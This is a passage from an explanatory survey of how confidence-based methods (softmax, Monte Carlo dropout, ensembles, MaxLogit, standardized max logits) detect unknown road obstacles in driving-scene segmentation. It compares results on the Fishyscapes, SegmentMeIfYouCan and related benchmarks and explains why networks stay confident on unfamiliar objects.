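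Shoeb and colleagues think the benchmarks hide a weakness in some methods, which work only within a narrow range of thresholds. A small error in setting the threshold can change the result a great deal, and engineers rarely have many labelled unknown objects to set it with. AP doesn't measure this sensitivity because it depends only on the order of the scores. Two methods with the same ranking have the same AP, even if one gives crates and road very different scores and the other gives them scores that differ only in the third decimal place.

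Newer benchmarks address some of these problems. *DriveOSS* (2026), which uses three-dimensional point clouds instead of photographs, sets the threshold on a separate validation set and keeps it fixed for the test. *SAFe* (2026) reports results on another benchmark, ISSU, whose measures include recall at a false positive rate of 5%. An engineer could set the threshold for that rate using ordinary driving images with no unknown objects in them, provided the roads in the test look similar.

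The component scores also depend on a clean-up step that, by default, deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21 and 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 before counting. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they based these limits on the sizes of the true objects. For maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21, this step cuts the false regions at $\tau = 0.5$ from 9,624 to 1,503, loses only one correctly found obstacle, and raises the average F1 from 1.4% to 6.9%. It makes almost no difference to this method on RoadAnomaly21.

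A carmaker could filter out small regions too, but would have to choose the limit without knowing what will appear on the road. The benchmark's limits are larger than the smallest objects in the data, which cover 18 pixels on RoadObstacle21 and 122 on RoadAnomaly21, so the filter would delete even a perfect outline of either one. Participants can avoid this by submitting their own finished masks. Shoeb and colleagues object that the deletion penalises methods that pick out fine detail and lets others produce small false alarms without penalty.

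### Distance, braking and consequences

None of these metrics accounts for an object's distance, the car's speed or the consequences of a collision. On RoadAnomaly21, a tent on the verge counts as much per pixel as one in the lane. Missing a crate in one frame and finding it in the next may delay the car's response by a fraction of a second, while never finding it may cause a crash. The component score does not distinguish between these misses. Chan and colleagues warn against reading their results as safety guarantees.

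Software that detects ordinary traffic can score well on accuracy while missing a dangerous object. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for driving perception, gives an example in which a car approaches a junction and its software fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the software detects most of the other objects. The proposed safety score falls from 0.74 in the first frame to 0.04 in the twenty-eighth as the undetected vehicle gets closer.

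*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures errors by how they would affect driving. One metric is the hardest braking that a missed object would require, and another is the total speed that a car would lose to persistent false alarms. These metrics score misses and false alarms separately, whereas F1 combines them. But they require distances and speeds, which are not available from a single web photograph like those in RoadAnomaly21.

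## How did softmax, dropout and ensembles score?

Maximum softmax, softmax entropy and Monte Carlo dropout beat random guessing on every dataset in the two main benchmarks, but mostly by too little to be useful in a car. The only ensemble in those benchmarks scored close to random guessing, although ensembles did much better in other studies.

### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues ran all their methods on versions of DeepLab-v3+. Each table cell gives the AP, then the FPR95, both in percent, on the hidden test images.

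| Dataset | Random guess | Maximum softmax | Softmax entropy | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.3 / 95.0 | 1.8 / 44.8 | 2.9 / 44.8 | 9.8 / 38.5 |
| Static | 2.5 / 95.0 | 12.9 / 39.8 | 15.4 / 39.8 | 48.7 / 15.5 |
| Web, March 2019 | 2.6 / 95.0 | 17.7 / 33.6 | 23.6 / 33.4 | 52.1 / 15.9 |
| Web, June 2019 | 2.8 / 95.0 | 17.8 / 38.1 | 23.8 / 37.8 | 54.7 / 15.3 |

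On Lost and Found, softmax entropy has an AP of only 2.9%, though this is about ten times the guessing level. Averaged over all levels of recall, about 97 of every 100 flagged pixels belong to something ordinary. Entropy has a higher AP than maximum softmax on all four datasets but almost the same FPR95. The extra information in entropy seems to improve the top of the ranking without helping to catch the unknown objects that the network labels most confidently.

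All these scores have a much lower AP on Lost and Found than on Static. Blum and colleagues attribute this to very small objects and to scenery unlike that of Cityscapes. Rarer anomalous pixels lower any method's AP but not its FPR95, so FPR95 better shows how much harder the real photographs were. Maximum softmax's FPR95 is only five points worse on Lost and Found than on Static, but dropout's rises from 15.5% to 38.5%, so dropout lost much of its advantage on real photographs.

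Dropout also made the network worse at its main task, segmenting the known classes. Its mean intersection over union (mIoU) across these classes, the usual measure of segmentation accuracy, was 73.8% on Cityscapes, compared with 80.3% for the standard network.

Dropout may not account for all of that loss. Blum and colleagues took the standard network ready-trained, with a backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) called Xception-71. For dropout, they followed Mukhoti and Gal in using the smaller Xception-65, and trained the network on Cityscapes themselves. They did not report a plain softmax score for this retrained network, so we can't tell how much of dropout's higher AP comes from comparing several passes and how much from the retraining.

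Softmax was better at detecting ordinary mistakes than unknown objects. In a separate test on foggy, damaged or otherwise difficult street images, Blum and colleagues checked whether each score picked out pixels of known classes that the network had mislabelled. Softmax entropy had an AP of 68.4%, against 38.9% for guessing. For dropout, predictive entropy reached 73.8% and mutual information 70.4%. However, the dropout network was much less accurate on these images, with an mIoU of 30.3% against 45.5% for the softmax network. Guessing gets a higher AP when there are more mistakes, so dropout's higher AP may not reflect better uncertainty estimates.

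### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues tested maximum softmax, dropout and an ensemble on their own two datasets and on two versions of Lost and Found. They used mutual information as the anomaly score for both dropout and the ensemble. The cells again give AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Score | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | Lost and Found, test part without children and bicycles |
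|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 14.4 / 95.0 | 0.3 / 95.0 | 0.3 / 95.0 | 0.8 / 95.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 30.1 / 33.2 |
| Dropout | 28.9 / 69.5 | 3.7 / 50.6 | 14.4 / 47.8 | 36.2 / 36.0 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 / 91.1 | 1.1 / 77.2 | 0.3 / 90.4 | 2.9 / 82.0 |

On RoadAnomaly21, softmax and dropout have about twice the AP of random guessing, while the ensemble is only three points above guessing. On the public Fishyscapes images, the ensemble's AP is the same as guessing. A method trained on stand-in outliers reached about 85% on both RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, so a high score is possible on those images.

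The last two columns come from the same recordings, but maximum softmax has an AP of 5.6% in one and 30.1% in the other. The guessing levels differ by much less. Fishyscapes scores the whole scene, while the original Lost and Found labels cover only the road and the objects on it. This suggests that many of the worst false alarms on the Fishyscapes version are on buildings, vegetation and other things beside the road. A planner could ignore those if it had the road's location.

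All three methods do even worse on scores that count objects. The average component F1 on RoadAnomaly21 is 5.9% for softmax, 4.9% for dropout and 3.4% for the ensemble. On RoadObstacle21 the figures are 6.9%, 1.0% and 1.3%, in the same order. At an overlap threshold of 0.5 on the public Fishyscapes images, softmax finds one of the 165 objects and marks 199 false regions. Dropout finds five objects, and the ensemble finds three and marks 1,643 false regions.

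More passes also take more time. Maximum softmax took 1.2 seconds per image, which is already too long for a moving car, and dropout took 19.7 seconds. Both ran on the same graphics card but used different networks.

### Size, type of object and road surface

Chan and colleagues found that methods outlined large objects better than small ones within each dataset. Object size doesn't explain the differences between datasets. Objects in RoadAnomaly21 take up about forty times as much of the picture, on average, as those in RoadObstacle21, yet maximum softmax did worse on them, with an FPR95 of 72.0% compared with 16.6%. One likely reason is that scoring covers only the road in RoadObstacle21, but also covers unfamiliar backgrounds in RoadAnomaly21.

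They also split RoadAnomaly21 by type of object, leaving out the seven images that show both animals and vehicles. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Score | Animals (59 images) | Unusual vehicles (23 images) | Other objects (11 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 25.2 / 75.6 | 30.2 / 71.9 | 26.1 / 57.7 |
| Dropout | 24.8 / 74.0 | 35.2 / 72.2 | 20.1 / 62.3 |
| Ensemble | 16.7 / 91.3 | 18.8 / 89.7 | 10.4 / 85.6 |

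AP values can't be compared across columns, because each group has a different share of anomalous pixels and Chan and colleagues did not publish those shares. FPR95 can be compared, since random guessing gives 95% in every group. At the threshold that catches 95% of the animal pixels, maximum softmax also flags three quarters of the other pixels.

The confidence baselines had a slightly worse FPR95 on animals than on vehicles. The difference is only two to four points on a few dozen images, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that these baselines are good at detecting animals. The methods designed for anomalies had more trouble with vehicles, as one might expect, since a tractor looks more like one of the known classes than a cow does.

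The type of road made a much larger difference. On RoadObstacle21, the AP of maximum softmax was 69.3% on dark asphalt with wet leaves, 43.4% on grey asphalt, 11.7% on cracked road beside snow, 4.8% on a motorway and 2.1% where sunlight reflected off a wet surface. The reflection images are the largest group, at 72 of 327.

The pooled AP of 15.7% is lower than the scores for most individual surfaces, because false alarms from one bright, wet road can rank above obstacles on every other road in the shared ranking. Setting a separate threshold for each surface would give better results, but the car would first have to recognise the surface.

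### Simple scores beyond the softmax

Both benchmarks included other scores that an engineer can add to an ordinary segmentation network. ODIN, originally a method for classifying whole images, is a modified maximum softmax. It divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. It also changes every pixel of the input slightly to raise the highest probability, which is meant to increase the network's confidence more for known objects than for unknown ones.

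Other methods look at the features, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each part of the image before it decides on a class. An unknown object may get a confident label and still have unusual features. The Mahalanobis score fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class in the training data, with mean $\hat\mu_c$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_c$. The anomaly score of a pixel with features $h$ is its distance to the nearest class:

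$$s = \min_c\,(h-\hat\mu_c)^{T}\,\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h-\hat\mu_c)$$

The covariance makes a given deviation count for less in directions where the class itself varies a lot.

Blum and colleagues introduced learned embedding density, which trains a second network, a normalizing flow, to estimate how likely each set of features is among the Cityscapes training images. It does not assume a particular shape for the distribution of features. Less likely features get higher anomaly scores.

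| Score (AP in percent) | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, public part | Lost and Found, test part without children and bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 15.7 | 5.6 | 30.1 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 20.9 | 32.9 | 55.0 |
| Learned embedding density | 37.5 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 61.7 |

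Of these additions, only ODIN had a higher AP than plain softmax on all four datasets. It took 16.7 seconds per image in Chan and colleagues' test. Blum and colleagues had left it out of their benchmark because changing the temperature hardly helped in early experiments, and changing the input needed more memory than their graphics card had.

The feature scores depend heavily on whether the scene resembles the training data. Learned embedding density has the highest AP in the table on the Lost and Found test images and on RoadAnomaly21, but only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues attribute the low score to the dataset's variety of road surfaces. Gravel is drivable, but its features are unusual for a network trained on German city streets.

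Scores on the Fishyscapes Web datasets were similarly sensitive to appearance. The best version of embedding density combines several layers of the network and flags a pixel only if its features are unlikely in all of them. Its AP fell from 78.9% in March 2019 to 41.9% in June, after Blum and colleagues changed both the objects and the way they pasted them. Dropout rose from 52.1% to 54.7% over the same period, and maximum softmax stayed at about 18%. On the hidden Lost and Found images, this version of embedding density reached only 4.3%, compared with 9.8% for dropout.

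Blum and colleagues also tried a simpler density measure, which compares each part of a test image with its 20 nearest neighbours among the training features. To keep the search manageable, they used one layer of the network and 1,000 of the 2,975 training images. This measure reached an AP of 44.0% on Static and 3.5% on Lost and Found. A variant that checks whether the neighbours' classes agree with the predicted class scored only 15.8% and 0.8%.

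Dirichlet networks had the highest AP of any method on the hidden Lost and Found images, 34.3%. They predict a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and training makes this distribution narrow for known classes and flat for outliers. Blum and colleagues used Cityscapes void pixels as the outliers in training, so the resulting score is not a pure confidence score.

The method had a poor FPR95 of 47.4% on Lost and Found. On Static and the two Web editions, its FPR95 was between 78% and 94%, not far from guessing. It evidently ranked some objects very high and missed parts of others almost completely. Training was often unstable, and the mIoU fell to 70.5%.

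### Was the comparison fair?

In Chan and colleagues' results, dropout and ensembles seem to do worse than maximum softmax, but they ran the methods on different networks. Maximum softmax, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance used a version of DeepLab-v3+ with a newer backbone and an mIoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. Dropout used the older Xception version, which they list at 80.3%.

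The real gap may be wider. Blum and colleagues measured an accuracy of 80.3% for the standard Xception network and 73.8% for the one with dropout. Chan and colleagues took their dropout method from Blum's benchmark, so the 80.3% they list may well be the accuracy of the network without dropout.

Even so, dropout had a higher AP than maximum softmax on three of Chan and colleagues' four datasets, as it did on all four Fishyscapes datasets. The exception is RoadObstacle21, where dropout scored 3.7% and maximum softmax 15.7%. The difference is large, but it comes from one dataset and two networks of unequal quality. It could mean that dropout performs badly on unfamiliar road surfaces, or only that the older network does.

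The ensemble is harder to judge because Chan and colleagues don't include it in their list of networks, so there is no architecture, mIoU or running time to compare.

Before the clean-up step that removes small regions, the ensemble produces 1,528,861 false regions on the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Maximum softmax produces 713 and dropout 1,391. The ensemble's false regions, about 15,000 per image, look more like noise than doubt about particular objects. Its pixel F1 at its best threshold is 27.8%, compared with about 25% for flagging every pixel in the dataset.

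The choice of score may have contributed. Mutual information is low for pixels about which all the members are equally undecided, while predictive entropy is high. Neither benchmark reports predictive entropy for unknown objects, although Blum and colleagues found that it detected ordinary mistakes better than mutual information did. Each member of an ensemble is an ordinary segmentation network with its own softmax score. If those scores resemble the ones in the tables, averaging the members' probabilities should detect unknown objects considerably better than guessing.

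### Ensembles and dropout on other datasets

A fairer test uses the same network for every method. *MUAD* (Franchi, Yu and colleagues, 2022) did this on 10,413 simulated street images. Its training images exclude nine classes: trains, motorcycles, bicycles, bears, cows, deer, moose, food stands and garbage bags. They also show only normal weather, while some test images add fog, rain or snow at medium or high intensity.

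The table compares maximum softmax, dropout and ensembles on DeepLab-v3+ and on SegFormer-B0, a small transformer network. Scores are FPR95 in percent, and guessing would score 95.

| Network and method | Normal weather | Medium fog, rain or snow | Heavy fog, rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab-v3+, maximum softmax | 39.4 | 67.5 | 75.5 |
| DeepLab-v3+, dropout | 45.8 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| DeepLab-v3+, ensemble | 37.6 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
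| SegFormer-B0, maximum softmax | 41.1 | 58.8 | 70.1 |
| SegFormer-B0, dropout | 34.4 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| SegFormer-B0, ensemble | 33.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 |

Ensembles scored best in normal weather on both networks, and dropout scored best in bad weather. The gains over plain softmax were modest. In normal weather on DeepLab-v3+, the ensemble's extra networks raised the AP from about 26% with softmax to about 28%, while dropout scored about 22%.

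Ensembles also did best on most measures in a later test on the same dataset. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for comparing uncertainty methods, used a different segmentation network, U-Net. An ensemble of four beat the other methods, including dropout with ten passes, on most measures of out-of-distribution detection and related tasks.

Results on the CAOS datasets support the same conclusion, although their AP values are low. *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* (2020) reports that ensembles of DeepLab-v3+ networks had an AP of 8.3% and an FPR95 of 30.3% on the simulated StreetHazards images. On a version of BDD-Anomaly with 361 test images, they had an AP of 5.2% and an FPR95 of 28.6%. Guessing would score an AP of about 1% on the later version of BDD-Anomaly, which has 810 images, based on Chan and colleagues'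 pixel counts.

*Anomaly Discovery in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation Comparison Networks* (2021) lists a better AP for dropout than for an ensemble on BDD-Anomaly (6.5% against 6.0%), but a worse FPR95 (33.4% against 25.0%). In *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), dropout does slightly better than maximum softmax on BDD data, with an AP of 4.3% against 3.7% and an FPR95 of 16.6% against 24.5%.

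These papers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports exactly the same ensemble figures for StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly as the 2020 paper, and the same ensemble row for RoadAnomaly21 as Chan and colleagues. Four of the five people who wrote the 2020 paper also worked on MUAD.

Still, ensembles in these studies have an FPR95 between 25% and 38%, except on MUAD's bad-weather images, where the worst is 73%. In Chan and colleagues' tests the range is 77% to 91%. Familiar roads and buildings may partly explain the difference, since the networks in the other studies trained and tested on images from the same source. But Chan and colleagues' ensemble also failed on the Lost and Found images, where maximum softmax had an FPR95 of 33% to 41%, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.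 Their near-chance result is therefore weak evidence against ensembles in general. The other studies support a small advantage over a single network, with several times the computation.

### The same scores on newer networks

The poor softmax scores are well established for the convolutional networks of 2019 to 2021, but they may not apply to current networks. Recent comparison tables can't always show whether they do, because some reprint old results. For example, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists maximum softmax with an AP of 40.4% and an FPR95 of 60.2% on the public images of RoadAnomaly21, and an AP of 43.4% and an FPR95 of 3.8% on those of RoadObstacle21. All four numbers are identical to those Chan and colleagues published in 2021.

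Those public sets also contain only 10 and 30 images. With the same network, maximum softmax has an AP of 43.4% on the public part of RoadObstacle21 and 15.7% on the test part.

*OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 40.3% and an FPR95 of 10.4% for maximum softmax on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, compared with the 1.8% and 44.8% that Blum and colleagues measured. The softmax formula has not changed since 2019, so the improvement must come from the network, the choice of images or how the test was run.

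Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, reran the confidence baselines on frames from three video datasets and included a random score. Lost and Found and SOS show German roads, and LidarSOD shows Indian ones. They also tested the maximum logit, the highest raw score before the softmax, which keeps information about the score's absolute level that the softmax discards.

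| Score (AP in percent) | Lost and Found | SOS | LidarSOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Softmax entropy | 5.7 | 39.2 | 2.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 7.3 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| Maximum logit | 10.4 | 74.4 | 1.8 |
| Maximum softmax on a video network | 60.5 | 57.2 | 1.1 |

The same score ranges from 1.8% to 72.2% depending on the dataset, although random guessing would get less than 1% on each. Maximum softmax beats entropy on Lost and Found and SOS, the opposite of what Blum and colleagues found. On SOS it also beats Mask2Anomaly, a specialised method that reached 64.8%.

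The last row uses Mask2Former-Video, a network that segments several frames together. It raises the AP of maximum softmax on Lost and Found from 7.3% to 60.5% but lowers it on the other two datasets. Rai and colleagues made the task easier by removing obstacles under 225 pixels from SOS and Lost and Found, and those under 100 pixels from LidarSOD.

The clearest evidence about the network's role comes from *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024), which describes a winning entry that used plain maximum softmax and no outlier training. Its designers started from DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a very large set of general images, added a single linear layer to predict the classes, and trained the result on Cityscapes alone.

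They also varied the pre-training. Two networks of the same size, with the same linear layer, were tested on the same mix of SegmentMeIfYouCan images and Cityscapes scenes containing artificial objects. The network that started from DINOv2 had an AP of 58.9% and an FPR95 of 20.2%. The one that started from ImageNet, a much smaller collection, had 30.0% and 38.6%. The guessing level was the same for both, so the difference comes from what the networks had learned before they saw any street scenes. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the winners' own paper, concludes that DINOv2 pre-training helps especially with unknown objects in real scenes.

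A larger DINOv2 network with finer image patches reached an AP of 81.7% using the same softmax score. When both used the same patch size, the largest network reached a lower AP than the second largest (74.3% against 76.7%), even though it segmented known classes more accurately.

The early finding therefore holds only in part. An engineer still cannot assume that a softmax score will reveal unknown objects just because the network segments known ones well, but softmax confidence is not inherently useless for this purpose. However, even the 81.7% network has an FPR95 of 12.9%. At the proportions of road and obstacle pixels in RoadObstacle21, that rate would produce more than forty wrongly flagged pixels for every correct one.

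## Why does a network stay confident on an unknown object?

A confidence score can miss a crate in two ways. The network may label the crate "road" with near certainty, which gives it a very low anomaly score. Or its confidence may be slightly low on the crate but much lower on kerbs, distant bicycles and wet asphalt, so the crate ranks far below them as an anomaly. Engineers can sometimes fix a poor ranking by computing the score differently from the same network's output, but fixing a confident wrong label requires a different network or another source of information.

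### Classes that cover everything

The last layer of a segmentation network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel's features. Training adjusts the features and weights so that road pixels get their highest logit for "road", car pixels for "car", and so on. This sets borders between the classes in feature space, but no training example marks where "road" should end and "unknown" should begin. Each class's region therefore extends away from these borders without limit.

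Suppose a toy network separates road from sidewalk using a single feature, $x$, and the "road" logit exceeds the "sidewalk" logit by $2x$. In the training images, road pixels have values around 2 and sidewalk pixels around −2. The network gives a typical road pixel a 98.2% probability of being road. It gives a crate pixel with $x = 5$ a probability of 99.995%, although no training pixel looked like it. Softmax confidence rises with a pixel's distance from the border between classes, even if the pixel is far from the training data, so the network can be more confident about a crate than about real road.

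Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in a large family of networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU networks alternate this step with weighted sums. The proof also covers networks with convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling, but not transformers such as SegFormer, whose attention layers work differently.

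A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within one region, every unit is either on or off, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input cannot keep switching between them, and eventually it stays in one. From then on, the gap between the highest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax turns this growing gap into certainty:

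$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Here $f_k$ is the logit of the winning class. The result holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature, as ODIN does, does not change the result, because the gap between the logits still grows without limit.

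### Why the proof says little about crates

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled.

Experimenters tested this scaling on small image classifiers, using random noise as input. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. But when the experimenters forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the networks still classified between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images with over 95% confidence.

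A network can therefore be highly confident on meaningless input that stays within the limits of an image. A crate on a road differs from noise because its colours, edges and lighting are ordinary, and most of the picture around it is familiar.

In another experiment, closer to the problem on the road, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the average probability of the top class on various other images. Spreading the probability evenly would give 10%. They then retrained the network to give low confidence on noise, including the most misleading variations they could find near each noise image.

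| Test images | Ordinary training | Retrained against noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other classes) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |

Confidence falls on unfamiliar photographs but stays far above 10%. The retraining removed the overconfidence on noise and much of it on house numbers, but made no real difference on photographs of other objects and of classrooms. Overconfidence far from the training data therefore seems to be at least partly a separate problem from overconfidence on ordinary photographs, and crates are a case of the second.

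A later fix has the same limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the extra class outweighs all the original ones once an input is far enough away. But a crate may be too close to the known classes for this guarantee to help.

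Some evidence also comes from street scenes, where Blum and colleagues plotted the features of individual images in two dimensions. The unknown object's features were well separated from those of the street in an example where their density method detected it, but lay closer to those of known classes in an example where the method failed. They could not tell whether the segmentation network had given the object and the street the same features or whether their density model was too crude to separate them. If the features are the same, no score computed from them can find the object.

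Better features should then help even if the score is computed the same way. This fits the BRAVO results, where pre-training on a larger and more general set of images roughly doubled the AP of plain maximum softmax.

Adding an "unknown" answer evidently does not by itself stop a classifier from extrapolating too confidently. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) trained a small second network to sort features from an already trained segmentation network into known and unknown, using pasted objects as examples of the unknown. With standard training, the second network was overconfident on new data, particularly in parts of the feature space with few training examples. Hölle and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by having the network predict a distribution of probabilities, which widens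 where evidence is scarce.

### When every member gives the same wrong answer

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles cannot catch a confident mistake if every pass or network makes it. Take an ensemble of two members and only two classes, road and sidewalk:

| Pixel | "Road", first member | "Road", second member | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | 97% | 97% | 0.13 | 0 |
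| Kerb | 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The entropies are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Any mutual information threshold low enough to flag the crate also flags the kerb. The kerb has higher predictive entropy than the crate, too.

Ensemble members are likely to agree because they learn from the same images with the same labels and usually have the same architecture. They differ only in their random starting weights and other chance effects of training. If a low, grey box resembles road in the Cityscapes images in texture and position, every member may have learned to rely on that resemblance. Dropout passes have even more in common, because they all use one set of trained weights. In the version Blum and colleagues tested, the layers before the first dropout layer also give identical results in every pass.

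The theorem about ReLU networks allows two networks to become certain of different classes for the same input, in which case their mutual information would be high. Only experiments can show whether this happens for crates, and neither Blum and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues report how often ensemble members or dropout passes agree on unknown objects.

Monte Carlo dropout had an FPR95 of 50.6% on RoadObstacle21. The 5% of obstacle pixels where its predictions disagreed least therefore scored lower than about half of the ordinary road pixels. This is only indirect evidence of confidence on unknown objects, because the predictions could have agreed about the obstacles, disagreed about the road, or both.

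Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) compared softmax and dropout on the same architecture in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, the paper that introduced CAOS. They measured disagreement between dropout passes by variance instead of mutual information. On the simulated StreetHazards images, dropout had a slightly higher AP than maximum softmax (7.5% against 6.6%) but a far worse FPR95 (79.4% against 33.7%). One would expect this if the passes disagreed strongly about some objects and hardly at all about others. The pattern did not hold on BDD-Anomaly, where dropout did better on both measures.

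### Kerbs and rare classes

Street scenes contain many boundaries like the kerb in the example. Two ensemble members may both recognise the road and the sidewalk but place the line between them a few pixels apart, so they confidently disagree about the pixels in between. Single networks also have trouble at boundaries. Hendrycks and colleagues found many false alarms along the outlines of ordinary objects.

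Rare classes cause false alarms too. Hölle and colleagues note that road and sky fill much of the training data while bicycles are rare, and that uncertainty-based methods often flag rare known classes as unknown objects. Even a common class can vary in appearance, since a "car" pixel may show a windshield, a door or a tyre.

The maximum logit avoids part of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed it as an anomaly score, call it MaxLogit:

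$$s = -\max_c z_c$$

Unlike the softmax, it keeps the overall level of the logits. Three pixels with invented logits show the effect:

| Pixel | Road | Sidewalk | Person | Maximum softmax score | MaxLogit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.003 | −10 |
| Kerb | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 | −9 |
| Crate | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | −5 |

Maximum softmax ranks the kerb well above the crate, because two classes share the kerb's probability. MaxLogit puts the crate first.

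Hendrycks and colleagues designed MaxLogit to address a similar problem in classifiers with hundreds of classes. If several classes look alike, the softmax divides the probability among them, and a familiar object gets low confidence. Their results on whole images fit this explanation reasonably well. Switching to MaxLogit barely changed the ROC area for a network with ten classes (from 90.1% to 90.2%), but raised it from 76.0% to 85.8% for a network with 365 types of scene and from 85.2% to 87.2% for one with the thousand object classes of ImageNet.

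On the street scenes of StreetHazards, MaxLogit had an AP of 10.6% and an FPR95 of 26.5%, better than both softmax and dropout. On BDD-Anomaly, it lowered the FPR95 from softmax's 24.5% to 14.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated these figures for each image and averaged them, so they aren't comparable with results that pool all the pixels. They also saw fewer false alarms with MaxLogit at borders between classes, though still many. They suggest, but did not test, that this may be because the logit of one class rises as the other's falls across a border, which keeps the maximum about the same.

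### Putting the classes on one scale

MaxLogit also has a weakness, because the typical range of the highest logit differs between predicted classes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) found this in *Standardized Max Logits* by plotting the highest logits class by class. An unknown object that the network labels "road" can have a higher logit than a real train that it correctly labels "train", so a single threshold flags the train as unknown first.

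Their remedy is to compare each pixel with others of the same predicted class:

$$S = \frac{L - \mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

Here $L$ is the pixel's highest logit and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The mean $\mu_{\hat y}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\hat y}$ come from all training pixels that the network assigns to that class. The anomaly score is $-S$.

Suppose the highest logit averages 12 for pixels labelled "road" and 6 for pixels labelled "train", with a standard deviation of 2 for both. Under MaxLogit, a crate pixel labelled "road" with a logit of 8 looks more normal than a typical train pixel. After standardisation, the crate pixel's anomaly score is 2 and the typical train pixel's is 0.

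Jung and colleagues then dealt with the borders. They replaced the scores near each predicted border with averages from neighbouring pixels farther away from it, working inwards in four rounds. Finally, they smoothed the whole map to remove isolated pixels with odd scores. They tested each step with one network on the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images:

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
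| Maximum softmax | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| Softmax entropy | 13.9% | 44.9% |
| MaxLogit | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardised | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Standardised, borders suppressed | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| Standardised, borders suppressed, smoothed | 36.6% | 14.5% |

The AP rose sixfold without retraining or examples of unknown objects. Much of softmax's failure on these images therefore came from poor ranking, since the network's logits contained far more information about the objects than the softmax score used.

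Differences between classes seem to matter more than borders. Standardisation cut the FPR95 by more than half, and suppressing the borders afterwards cut it by less than one point. When Jung and colleagues applied the border and smoothing steps to plain MaxLogit, the AP fell by 1.5 points and the FPR95 rose by 2.6. They think this is because averaging across classes mixes values that aren't comparable.

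They also checked how false alarms would affect ordinary driving images. They set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the unknown pixels in the Fishyscapes images, then counted every flagged pixel in the Cityscapes validation images as a lost label. The network's mIoU dropped from 80.3% to 19.2% with maximum softmax and to 26.2% with MaxLogit, but only to 68.7% with the full method. The full method's extra steps added about 15 milliseconds to a running time of 61 milliseconds.

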